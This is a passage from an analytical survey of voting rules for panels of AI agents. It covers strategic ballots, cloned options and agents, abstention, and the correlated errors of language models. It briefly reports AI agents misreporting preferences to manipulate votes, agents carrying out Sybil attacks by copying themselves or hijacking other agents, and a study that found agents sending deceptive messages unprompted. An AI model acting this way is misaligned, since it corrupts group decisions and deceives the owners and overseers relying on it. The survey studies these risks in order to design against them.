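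The claim is wrong as a general statement about Borda. Borda said his method was "intended for only honest men", as Holliday and colleagues recall. In the burying example from the previous section, four agents who preferred A to the Condorcet winner B all had to bury B to elect A under Minimax. Under Borda, any three would be enough. This weakness may do no harm while one developer controls all of Lark's simulated stakeholders, since none of them has anything to gain, but it would matter if each stakeholder sent its own agent.

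### One agent or a coalition

The apparent conflict between the neural-network results and Durand's finding that IRV resists coalitions better than Minimax largely disappears once we separate one agent acting alone from several acting together. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated eight rules and found that IRV was the least vulnerable to strategic voting in general, while Borda, approval and range voting were among the most vulnerable.

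The burying example shows how Minimax and IRV can differ. Four agents rank A > B > C, two rank B > A > C, one ranks B > C > A and two rank C > B > A. A random order breaks ties. If everyone votes sincerely, B wins under both methods.

| Who submits false ballots | Minimax | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| One agent who prefers A | B still wins | A wins one time in three |
| All four agents who prefer A | A wins | A wins one time in three at best |

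Under IRV, the lone agent submits C > A > B. The three plans then tie on first-place votes, and A wins if the tie-break eliminates B. If a second agent submits the same ballot, A is eliminated first. Under Minimax, B still beats C six to three after one false ballot.

The lone agent's trick under IRV also depends on knowing the other ballots almost exactly. Suppose one of the two agents who rank B > A > C had instead ranked C > B > A. IRV would then elect A if everyone voted sincerely, but the same false ballot would elect C, the manipulator's last choice. An agent with only partial information might not know which situation it is in. This helps explain why Holliday and colleagues found IRV quite resistant to manipulation by networks, even though an ideal manipulator could gain more under IRV than under some other rules.

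The two kinds of study also differ greatly in their number of voters. Durand's tests used at least 1,000 voters, where one ballot almost never changes the result and only coalitions matter. Holliday and colleagues used at most 21, so a lone agent had a realistic chance of deciding the vote.

When a panel's agents have different owners and vote privately, the most likely threat is a lone manipulator with partial information, which favours Minimax or Split Cycle. If one firm runs several of the agents, it can coordinate their ballots and knows at least how those agents will vote, so an IRV hybrid is safer. The neural-network study didn't include IRV hybrids, so we don't know how well they would resist a lone agent with partial information. Borda does badly against both threats.

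### Testing language models

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests whether a language model with all the necessary information can find a false ballot that gets a better outcome than a truthful one. The model receives its assigned true ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, then submits a ballot.

The benchmark contains 600 elections with three, four or five options, divided equally among plurality, Borda, approval, IRV and Copeland. Only half of them have a false ballot that would give the model a better result. Each election comes with four prompts. One asks the model to vote according to its true ranking, one tells it to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one gives it the role of an expert in voting theory.

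A program tries every valid ballot, at most 120 rankings or 32 approval ballots, and records which ones improve the result. This lets it score the model's answer exactly, without anyone judging the explanation. The scoring separates outcomes including the best possible false ballot, a false ballot that gains something, one that misses an available gain, one submitted when no gain was possible, and an invalid answer.

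The paper plans 9,600 responses from four model configurations but reports only baselines, with no results from language models. When a gain was possible, a random ballot achieved one 22% of the time overall. The rate was 30% for IRV, 27% for plurality, 22% for Copeland, 19% for approval and 13% for Borda. The benchmark includes equal numbers of manipulable elections for every rule, however rare they are, so these rates measure only the share of possible ballots that succeed once an opportunity exists. They don't establish that Borda is the safest of the five.

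Some of the scores may also overstate attempted manipulation. A ranking counts as insincere if it differs from the true ranking in any way, but plurality uses only first places. A model that accidentally swaps its third and fourth choices in a plurality election would count as having attempted a manipulation, even though the swap couldn't affect the result. The sincere prompt gives a rough measure of such mistakes, since a model that follows it has no reason to misreport its ranking.

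Tests on related tasks suggest that language models can gain by misreporting their preferences, but not reliably. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that assign agents to partners or places according to submitted rankings. The agents were mostly truthful under two procedures that give them no reason to lie. Agents with full information could successfully manipulate the Boston mechanism, which rewards some false rankings because it gives priority to first choices. Some agents also gained by misreporting under EADA, a more complicated procedure, but in several cases where manipulation was possible, misreporting often left the agent worse off.

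Bad attempts at strategic voting are also a problem for a panel, because burying that backfires can elect the option most agents like least. A designer who expects agents to vote strategically can't assume that they will do it skillfully.

Language models also know less about voting rules than their fluent answers suggest. In February 2026, Peters (2026) gave several models 25 questions on voting theory, reported in *Social Choice Quiz Results*. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 got 12 each. All the questions were in one prompt, so the quiz also tested whether a model could keep them separate. Newer models have since replaced these. An agent can also exploit a rule without knowing any theory if it has code that counts the ballots.

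Elections among agents provide weaker evidence. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of language-model agents repeatedly elected a manager. In groups built on different models, the incumbent lost only 4 of 48 elections, because the votes against it were split among several challengers. Strategic voters who wanted a change would have united behind one challenger. However, these agents may not have missed a chance to do so, because a vote for one challenger doesn't show whether the agent also preferred the other challengers to the incumbent. Ranked ballots would have recorded those preferences.

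### When every voter learns

In the studies so far, one agent or coalition responds to fixed ballots. If every agent is looking for an advantage, each one's best ballot depends on how the others are learning to vote.

In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained all the voters in simulated elections by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats the actions that earn it more reward. Up to 40 voters used approval ballots to elect several of up to 20 options. When voters knew one another's preferences and had an opportunity to misreport their own, they learned to do so, often by withholding approval from their favourite. This can help when the favourite will win a place anyway and the rule would count that approval against the voter's other choices.

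When preferences were private, the same kind of voter settled on a much simpler strategy and approved its top few options without skipping any. No voter could gain much by changing strategy, but voters approved too few options for the good of the group. Requiring each voter to approve at least 40% as many options as there were places, rounded down, raised total welfare in about half of 576 experiments and lowered it in 3%.

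This supports keeping preferences private, though the details may not carry over to ranked ballots and a single winner. Withholding approval from a favourite can help a voter when the group elects several options, but it mostly hurts the voter when only one can win.

Learning can also lead to reasonable results when the winner isn't secret. In *Learning agents for iterative voting*, Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017) simulated agents that voted repeatedly by plurality and adjusted their votes using rewards that depended on who won. Their collective decisions became comparable to those of well-known voting rules. Repeating a plurality vote lets agents abandon hopeless options and show which of the others they prefer. A Condorcet rule gets that information from one set of rankings.

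Repeated voting is riskier when everyone changes their vote at once. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies plurality voters who all see the latest totals and respond at the same time. In large electorates, they usually settle on two options after one update. They can fail to do so only if second and third place are within three votes, which becomes rare as the electorate grows. On a panel of nine with three options, second and third place are that close in every split except 5–4–0.

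In an example from the paper, four agents rank A > B > C, three rank B > A > C and two rank C > B > A, so B is the Condorcet winner. After seeing the first totals of four, three and two, the two who rank C first switch to B to stop A. At the same moment, the three who rank B first switch to A, because they like A almost as much and see C close behind B. A now leads by seven to two, although five of the nine agents prefer B to A.

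Copies of one model may be especially prone to this because they are likely to respond to the same totals in the same way. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* finds that Laslier's leader rule for approval ballots, which assumes that the other votes stay the same, may not be the best strategy when a voter expects similar voters to change their votes too. Problems also seemed more common with more options. A panel can avoid them by collecting one private ranking from each agent and counting once.

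### How much information makes a false ballot safe

Private ballots make manipulation risky, which may deter an agent's owner. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure how much protection this gives. They call a false ballot safe if, given the other ballots an agent knows, it never leads to a worse result for that agent than a sincere ballot and sometimes leads to a better one. A voting rule's RAT-degree (for "risk-avoiding truthfulness") is the smallest number of other ballots an agent might need to know to have a safe false ballot.

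Suppose nine agents vote by plurality, and one that ranks A > B > C knows six of the other ballots, four for B and two for C. A can get at most three votes, the agent's own and the two unknown ones. Voting for B therefore can't hurt the agent, and it prevents a tie between B and C if both unknown votes go to C. If the agent knew only five of the other ballots, A could still get four votes, so abandoning A would be a risk unless B had already won.

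Hartman and colleagues show that plurality requires slightly more than half the ballots to be known, the most they found for any rule that gives points for positions on a ballot. Other rules of this kind require between about *n*/*m* and *n*/2 known ballots, where *n* is the number of agents and *m* the number of options. For Borda with nine agents and three options, their bounds are two and five.

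Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, proves a similar limit for rules that use only first choices. It applies to every such rule that treats agents equally, elects any option that everyone ranks first, and never makes a winning option lose because another agent switched to it. Under any of these rules, a safe false ballot can exist once an agent knows half the ballots, rounded up, which is five on a panel of nine. For plurality, the number of ballots an agent must know also falls to five if a fixed order breaks ties, because the agent may then know that A would lose any tie.

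This measure can rank rules very differently from a count of manipulable profiles. Yoshimura's example is a rule that keeps the current plan unless every agent names the same alternative. When there are more voters than options, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles of any rule in its class. Yet an agent may need to know only one other ballot to manipulate it safely. Suppose an agent's first choice is A, but it also prefers B to the current plan. If it sees a ballot for B, it knows that A can't win, so it can name B without risk.

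Neither paper gives a figure for a Condorcet rule. The RAT-degree assumes an agent that refuses every gamble and happens to know the most useful ballots. The neural networks took gambles that helped them on average, and an agent told to maximise its owner's profit would probably do the same. A high RAT-degree therefore protects a panel only from cautious agents.

Hiding ballots does even less against a coalition. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) studies coalitions that know nothing about how outsiders vote, and proves impossibility results for rules that elect any option a majority ranks first, as all Condorcet rules do. Under these rules, five of nine agents can elect any option they agree on by ranking it first, whatever the other four do, so they don't need to see the other ballots.

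Secrecy also fails if an agent can predict the ballots. An agent that knows which model a rival runs on could give that model the same task and see how it ranks the options. The prediction would be less reliable if the rival had private instructions from its owner, which is one more reason to keep those instructions confidential.

Panels that vote repeatedly face a conflict between secrecy and checking the count. Publishing the head-to-head results after a vote can't affect that vote, but it gives agents useful information for the next one if their preferences stay similar. For recurring decisions, the panel could publish only the winner and let an independent auditor check the ballots. For a single decision, publishing everything has little downside.

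Hartman and colleagues also suggest that the panel should, with a small probability, adopt the first choice of a randomly chosen agent instead of using its normal rule. An agent that votes for something other than its favourite then risks missing a chance to have its favourite adopted. This works with plurality, but it doesn't deter burying under a Condorcet rule, because an agent can bury a rival while still ranking its favourite first.

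The panel could instead decide a small, randomly chosen share of votes by drawing an agent and two options at random and electing whichever option that agent ranks higher. Burying would then carry a slight risk. If the share were 1%, with nine agents and three plans, an agent that falsely swapped two plans in its ranking would get the one it likes less as a result about once in 2,700 votes. That would hardly deter an agent that weighs gains against losses. A larger share would deter more agents, but it would also elect more bad options.

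### Comparing ballots with stated preferences

A developer can also look for false ballots directly. Each agent could record its preferences and the reasons for them before it learns which options are likely to win, and an auditor could compare this record with the ballot. If a delivery robot recorded that spot B saves it ten minutes more than spot C but ranked C above B, the auditor would need to find out why.

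The check works best when the auditor has evidence that the agent didn't supply, such as the robot's travel logs or its owner's written instructions, because an agent that plans ahead can make the same false statement twice. Its private notes may not reveal the plan either. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated world where they gathered resources and could talk freely. Although no prompt mentioned deception or strategy, the researchers classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned and 21.65% when the agents were competing. The study looked at messages rather than ballots, but it is a good reason not to treat an agent's own account of its preferences as proof.

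A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either. Language models can rank the same options differently when the order of the list changes, so the auditor should first measure how much each agent's rankings vary when nothing is at stake. A false ballot that appears only when it would change the winner is much stronger evidence of manipulation than an occasional swap of two options.

An incentive to cast a false ballot isn't evidence that an agent cast one. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) examined small human elections in which each participant's stated willingness to lead helped decide the two runoff finalists. In 70% of them, at least one participant could have gained by acting differently, which suggests that people left these opportunities unused. An auditor who flagged every agent with something to gain would mostly flag honest agents.

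Testing agents before the vote avoids the problem of unknown preferences, because the developer assigns each agent its true ranking. The developer can then show the agent ballots that would let it gain by submitting a false ranking and see what it submits, as the June 2026 benchmark does. The test should include the agent's actual instructions, because an owner's request to "get the best result" may have the same effect as the benchmark's strategic prompt. It should also include votes in which the agent sees only the options, since that is all it will see if the panel keeps its ballots private.

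## Copied options, copied agents and abstention

An agent or its owner can change the result of a vote without submitting a false ranking. If agents may propose options, one of them can propose several versions of the same plan. If new agents may join the panel, an owner can start more copies of an agent and have each copy vote. People try both too, but running a second candidate takes a willing friend, and voting twice takes a second identity. A language model can rewrite a plan in seconds, and running another copy of an agent takes little more than computing time.

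Submitting copies of a model can raise its rank on public AI leaderboards, which rank models by votes between pairs of them. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) estimates that on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, submitting one clone could raise some models' rank by around eight places on average. Those leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and many scores were close together, so a small gain in score moved a model past several others. Copying helped much less on the general text leaderboard.

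### Copied options

Clones are options that every ballot ranks next to each other. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) calls a rule independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether a given option outside the group wins or whether some member of the group wins, though it may change which member wins.

When Tideman was 12, he exploited a rule that lacks this property. He and a girl named Michelle were running for class treasurer, and he also nominated Michelle's best friend. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and the friend's 11.

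A copy can hurt the original option under one rule and help it under another. In the main example, four agents rank A > B > C, three rank C > B > A and two rank B > C > A. Someone then adds A2, a near-duplicate of A.

| Rule and ballots | A | A2 | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, without A2 | 4 | – | 2 | 3 | A |
| Plurality, if two of A's four supporters prefer A2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | C |
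| Borda, without A2 | 8 | – | 11 | 8 | B |
| Borda, if all nine agents rank A2 just below A | 17 | 8 | 16 | 13 | A |

Under plurality, A2 splits A's support and C wins. Under Borda, A gains a point from each of the nine agents, because they all rank it above A2, while B gains a point from only the five agents who prefer it to A. A therefore overtakes B, although a majority still prefers B to A.

Ranked Pairs elects B with or without A2, because B beats A and A2 by five to four and C by six to three. Every other Condorcet rule also elects B here, so copies can cause problems under these rules only when there is no Condorcet winner.

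Copying an option can remove the Condorcet winner, which is how Minimax fails. In the earlier example, Minimax elects D, a plan that loses to each of A, B and C. Every agent ranks D first or last, so A, B and C are clones. If only A and D were on the ballot, A would win by five to four. Adding B and C as variants of A creates a cycle in which each version loses to another by more than D loses to any of them, so D wins. Ranked Pairs elects one of the three versions because D beats none of them.

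A single copy can't do this to Minimax. At least one of the two versions doesn't lose to the other, so its largest loss stays the same. Tideman also showed that removing options outside the Smith set before applying Minimax doesn't fix the problem. In an example with 27 voters and five options, all five are in the Smith set, and withdrawing one of three clones changes the winner from a non-clone to a clone.

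Kemeny and Copeland fail because they add up results against every rival, so copying an option makes comparisons with it count more. In the cycle example, four agents rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and two rank C > A > B, and Kemeny elects A. Suppose someone adds three copies of C that every agent ranks just below C. The best order with B on top then has 30 disagreements and the best with A on top has 31, so Kemeny elects B. Copeland goes from a three-way tie to a tie between B and C. Ranked Pairs still elects A.

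| Rule | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|
| Schulze, Split Cycle | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes, with a suitable tie-break |
| IRV, alone or within the Smith set | Yes, with a suitable tie-break |
| Minimax | Only when clones come in pairs |
| Copeland, Kemeny, Black, Nanson | No |
| Plurality, Borda | No |
| Approval | Only if each agent approves all the copies or none |

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) contains a proof that Schulze's rule is independent of clones, and Holliday and Pacuit prove the same for Split Cycle. Tideman's original proof for Ranked Pairs left out some cases with equal margins. Zavist and Tideman covered those cases in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (1989) by using a particular tie-breaking rule.

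The tie-break matters for other rules too. If X and Y tie and the panel draws one at random, each has a one-in-two chance of winning. Adding two copies of Y that also tie raises the chance that some version of Y wins to three in four. Shuffling the options into a random priority order, as in the procedure described earlier, has the same flaw. Tideman's remedy is to draw a voter at random and elect the tied option that voter ranks highest. A panel whose agents propose the options should break ties this way.

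Near-duplicate options often aren't exact clones, because the definition fails if even one agent ranks another option between them, and independence of clones then guarantees nothing. Training methods that learn from people's choices between answers have the same problem, and the standard one behaves much like a Borda count. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding near-duplicate answers can significantly change the rewards this method learns. Their fix gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

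A panel could instead merge similar plans before the vote, but two plans with almost the same wording may differ in an important detail. Limiting how many options each owner can propose is safer, and it also keeps the ballot short, which makes a Condorcet winner more likely.

### Copied agents

Suppose five of nine agents prefer X to Y. If an owner on the losing side adds two copies of its agent, Y wins by six to five. Every Condorcet rule allows this, because they are all equivalent to majority rule when there are two options. Overturning a margin of *d* takes *d* + 1 extra copies, so an owner who can make unlimited copies can overturn any majority. An owner who casts more than half of the ballots decides every vote, however many options there are.

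Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an AI agent can carry one out by registering itself repeatedly or by compromising other agents so that they act on its behalf.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no agent ever gains by voting more than once. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, studied the simplest case, in which the extra ballots are exact copies of the agent's own. They also required participation, meaning that an agent never does worse by voting than by abstaining. They proved that no deterministic rule can meet both conditions and treat all the options alike.

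Suppose adding one copy of an agent's ballot changes the winner. The agent can't prefer the new winner, because it would then gain by copying itself, and it can't prefer the old winner, because the copy would then do better to abstain. With strict rankings, the agent must prefer one of the two, so the winner can't change. The result therefore can't depend on how many agents submitted each ranking, and a vote of 100 to 1 must have the same winner as a vote of 1 to 1. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that the rule must also ignore which agent cast which ballot, so it has no basis for choosing between the two options in a 1–1 vote.

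Rules that use chance do only slightly better. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule that treats options alike, satisfies participation and gives no agent a reason to cast extra ballots, whether identical or different. Each such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every ballot prefers the same one, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

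The ballots barely affect the outcome under these rules. If eight agents rank A > B > C and one ranks C > B > A, the agents disagree on every pair, so each plan wins a third of the time. Even if all nine rank A > B > C, A wins at most two thirds of the time, because one draw in three pairs B with C.

### Who gets a vote

A panel can escape Conitzer's result by making extra identities costly. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, worked out the best rule for two options when each agent's first ballot is free and each further one costs *c*, measured as a share of what the agent gains if its option wins. If X leads by *x* ballots to *y* and both have at least one, X wins with probability

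min{1, ½ + *c*(*x* − *y*)}

With *c* at 0.15, an option with a 5–4 lead wins 65% of the time, one with a 6–3 lead wins 95% of the time, and one with a 7–2 lead always wins. An extra ballot raises an option's chance of winning by at most 15 percentage points, so it is never worth more than it costs. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority's option wins approaches one.

If *c* is at least one half, the rule becomes ordinary majority rule. For a firm that stands to gain $10,000, this means each extra identity would have to cost at least $5,000, far more than a small registration fee.

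Owners who share the cost can also defeat the scheme. In a 2–2 tie with *c* at 0.15, the two agents on one side can each buy an extra ballot. This raises their option's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 30 points for a price of 15. Wagman and Conitzer's version that resists such groups gives an option leading 5–4 only a 54% chance of winning.

Giving each owner one ballot is simpler. If nine agents belong to four firms, the panel counts four ballots, and each firm decides how its own agents settle on a ranking. A firm then gains no votes by starting more copies. An even number of ballots makes ties more likely, but this is a minor drawback.

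This requires the panel to know who owns each agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent's identity to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, which makes new identities costly and their owners accountable. Credentials for individual agents aren't enough, since *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. The panel has to count owners, and it should treat companies under common control as one. Even then, an owner could hijack another firm's agent.

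Votes can also be weighted. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests weighting them in proportion to the computing power an agent contributes, the reputation it has earned or the tokens it holds. Splitting one agent into ten doesn't change its total computing power or tokens, so it doesn't gain any voting power. But if votes are weighted by computing power, a firm with more than half of it would win every vote. Reputation is easier to fake, because copies can report good experiences with one another.

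A cap could limit the power of the largest voters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes capping AI agents' share of voting power in decentralised autonomous organisations, which make decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain, and reports that none of these organisations currently enforces such a cap. A cap on each identity would again give owners a reason to split their voting power among several identities, so it would have to apply to each owner's total.

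If nobody can check who owns each agent, the panel can add virtual votes for the current plan. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, 2020) studies rules of this kind. Suppose up to two of nine ballots may be fake, and the panel adds two votes for the current plan. A new plan then needs at least six of the nine ballots to win, so even if both fake ballots support it, at least four of the seven genuine agents must support it too.

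The protection makes the current plan harder to change. If both fakes support it, a new plan needs votes from six of the seven genuine agents. With three possible fakes and three virtual votes, the fakes can block a plan that all six genuine agents want. This fits the limit in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), which reports that genuine voters can still make changes when up to one third of voters are fake.

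When firms have conflicting interests, giving each verified owner one ballot is the best of these remedies. An open panel that can't verify owners can use prices or head starts instead.

A panel looking for a correct answer can be misled when several agents repeat the same evidence, even if one developer runs every agent and nobody is cheating. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a language-model agent produce between 1 and 32 reports from a single source, then combined them as if they were independent. The share of estimated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. Adding independent sources instead of more reports removed the problem.

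Software can't reliably detect such repetition from the reports alone. Bara tested a method that grouped similar reports to estimate how many separate sources they drew on. Changing how the reports presented the evidence shifted the average estimate by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04. Developers should therefore record which sources each agent used.

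### When an agent does better by not voting

The no-show paradox occurs when an agent gets a result it prefers by staying away. Suppose six agents rank four plans and the panel uses Minimax:

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > D > C |
| 2 | B > D > C > A |
| 1 | D > C > A > B |
| 2 | C > A > B > D |

A seventh agent, which ranks A > B > C > D, is deciding whether to vote.

| Plan | Largest loss with six agents | Largest loss with seven |
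|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

Without the seventh agent, B and C tie, and each would have a one-in-two chance of winning a random tie-break. If the agent votes, C wins outright, although the agent prefers B to C. The agent's ballot puts A above B, which increases B's loss to A, and puts C above D, which reduces C's loss to D.

In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet rule can avoid the no-show paradox when there are at least four options and at least 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed that with four options, a Condorcet rule can avoid the paradox for up to 11 voters, but not for 12 or more. The impossibility from 12 voters also holds with more than four options.

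The proof came from a program that solves logic problems, but a person can check it. Suppose a Condorcet rule never produces the paradox, and ten agents cast these ballots: two rank A > B > D > C, three rank B > D > C > A, two rank D > C > A > B, and three rank C > A > B > D. Exchanging A with D and B with C gives the same ballots, so we can assume that the rule elects A or B.

1. Add two agents who rank A > B > C > D. The winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay away.
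2. Suppose it is A. Remove two agents who rank A last, then add one who ranks A > C > D > B. A must still win, but C is now the Condorcet winner.
3. Suppose instead it is B. Remove three agents: one who ranks D > C > A > B and two who rank C > A > B > D. The winner must now be B or D, or one of the three would have done better to stay away.
4. If it is B, add two agents who rank B > A > D > C. B must still win, but A is now the Condorcet winner.
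5. If it is D, remove one agent who ranks A > B > C > D and add three who rank D > C > B > A. D must still win, but B is now the Condorcet winner.

Every case ends in a contradiction, and the panel never has more than 12 agents.

For up to 11 voters, the program produced a rule as a table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible set of margins. The rule always elects an option from the Smith set and picks a Minimax winner in 99.8% of the entries. Brandt and colleagues conclude that strategic abstention need not be a concern for a committee of this size choosing among at most four options.

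That is true only if the committee uses a suitable rule. With four options, the paradox can occur under Minimax with seven or more voters, however it breaks ties, and under Kemeny with four or more. A panel of nine using either rule is therefore exposed. With three options, Minimax with a fixed tie-break order avoids the paradox for a panel of any size.

The paradox can't occur if there is a Condorcet winner both with and without the agent's ballot. If the ballot changes the Condorcet winner from X to Y, it must have turned a majority for X over Y into one for Y over X, so the agent prefers Y to X. An agent that can't see the other ballots will rarely know whether both counts have a Condorcet winner.

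Holliday and Pacuit consider a narrower failure more serious, in which adding voters who rank an option first makes it lose, or adding voters who rank it last makes it win. Minimax and Split Cycle prevent both. Ranked Pairs and Schulze can allow both, while IRV allows only the second. An owner would find it hard to accept that their agent's vote for a plan had defeated it. This is a point in favour of Split Cycle, which is also independent of clones.

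Requiring a ballot from every agent on a panel doesn't rule out abstention if agents may rank options equally. A ballot that ties every option doesn't change any margin, so under a rule that uses only margins it has the same effect as not voting.

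## What trials with language-model panels have found

In trials on questions with known answers, counting language models' rankings with Condorcet rules produced no clear gain in accuracy over plurality. Voting theory gives good reasons to expect a gain when agents make mistakes independently, but language models often make the same mistakes.

### Why rankings should help

Condorcet's jury theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is right. Suppose each of *n* agents is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

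Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are right. If *p* is 0.7, a panel of three is right 78% of the time and a panel of nine 90%. As the panel grows, this approaches certainty for any *p* above one half. Below one half, voting makes things worse. If *p* is 0.4, nine agents are right only 27% of the time.

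In 1988 Peyton Young worked out what Condorcet's model implies for full rankings. Suppose the options have a true order, and each agent puts each pair in that order with probability *p*, independently. To test a possible order, count its disagreements with the ballots, as Kemeny's rule does. If the order were true, each disagreement would be a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and each agreement a correct judgment with probability *p*. An order with *d* disagreements therefore makes the ballots likely in proportion to

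((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*

Since *p* is above one half, the most likely order is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny order.

In the main example, four agents rank A > B > C, three rank C > B > A and two rank B > C > A. The Kemeny order is B > C > A, with 11 disagreements. If *p* is 0.6 and all six orders were equally likely before the vote, B is the best plan with probability 61%, A with 21% and C with 18%. Plurality would elect A because it counts only first choices. Seven agents rank B second, which on this model is good evidence for B.

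The option at the top of the most likely order can differ from the option most likely to be best. In the 25-agent example, Kemeny elects A and Borda elects B. If agents get each pair right 52% of the time, B has a 31% chance of being best and A has 30%, because the orders with B first have a higher total probability, even though the single most likely order has A first. At 60%, A is much more likely than B to be best.

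### A panel can be right and still look divided

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often someone consulting a panel would see it disagree. They call a panel visibly split when at least two agents stand on each side of a two-option question. With *q* for 1 − *p*, the probability of a split is

1 − *q*^(*n*−1)(*np* + *q*) − *p*^(*n*−1)(*nq* + *p*)

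The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one agent is right and that at most one is wrong. Nine agents with *p* = 0.7 split 80% of the time, although their majority is right 90% of the time. With 20 agents and *p* = 0.9, the panel still splits about 61% of the time, although its majority is almost never wrong.

Larger panels split more often. If *p* is below 0.8, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to be right. This happens with 14 or more agents when *p* is 0.7, and with six or more when *p* is 0.6. These figures come from a model of independent agents, not from measurements. They show that disagreement alone is not a sign that a vote has failed.

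A larger majority is more likely to be right. When each agent has a 70% chance of being right, a five-to-four vote is also right 70% of the time, because four votes on each side cancel out, leaving one. A seven-to-two vote is right 98.6% of the time. A developer could therefore send close votes to a person and accept the rest, but only if the agents' errors are independent.

Sasahara and colleagues also suggest using the formula as a baseline. If a real panel splits less often than it predicts, and easy questions or unequal accuracy can't explain the shortfall, the agents are probably making the same mistakes.

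### How much models' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Independent agents with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On three other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

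Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than the jury theorem implies. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes. If *r* is the average correlation between two models' errors, *n* models carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

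independent ones. With *r* at 0.391, nine models count as 2.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the result can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Weighting the models by accuracy, or estimating each one's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Kohli did not test ranked ballots.

The comparison slightly favors the best single model, because Kohli identified it using the same questions. The answers counted as correct are also majority opinions, so some of the errors the models share may just be ways they all differ from human usage. But on a set of questions with definite answers, the nine models still counted as only two independent voters.

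Different models' forecasts overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more similar errors. It also reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

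More recent models share errors too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so a measure based on pairs, such as Kohli's, can miss some of the overlap. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

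A rule that picks one of the agents' answers cannot be right if every agent is wrong. Chen uses this to set an upper limit on what routing or voting can achieve, and finds that combining models rarely beats the best single model when answers can be checked. However, panels of different models did better than repeated samples from one model of similar quality.

A ranked vote can, in principle, exceed Chen's ceiling because it can elect an option that nobody ranks first. Suppose nine agents split evenly among three wrong answers, A, B and C, and all of them rank the right answer, R, second. R then beats each wrong answer by six votes to three. The agents must all rank the same list of answers, and the list must include R, so this method suits multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones.

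When agents share a mistake, their votes concentrate on one wrong option instead of splitting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

This helps explain why changing the voting rule often has so little effect. If more than half of the agents rank the same wrong option first, plurality, IRV and every Condorcet rule will elect it. Rankings can correct an error only when the wrong option leads without a majority and the agents who picked other wrong options still prefer the right one to the leader.

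### Trials with Condorcet rules

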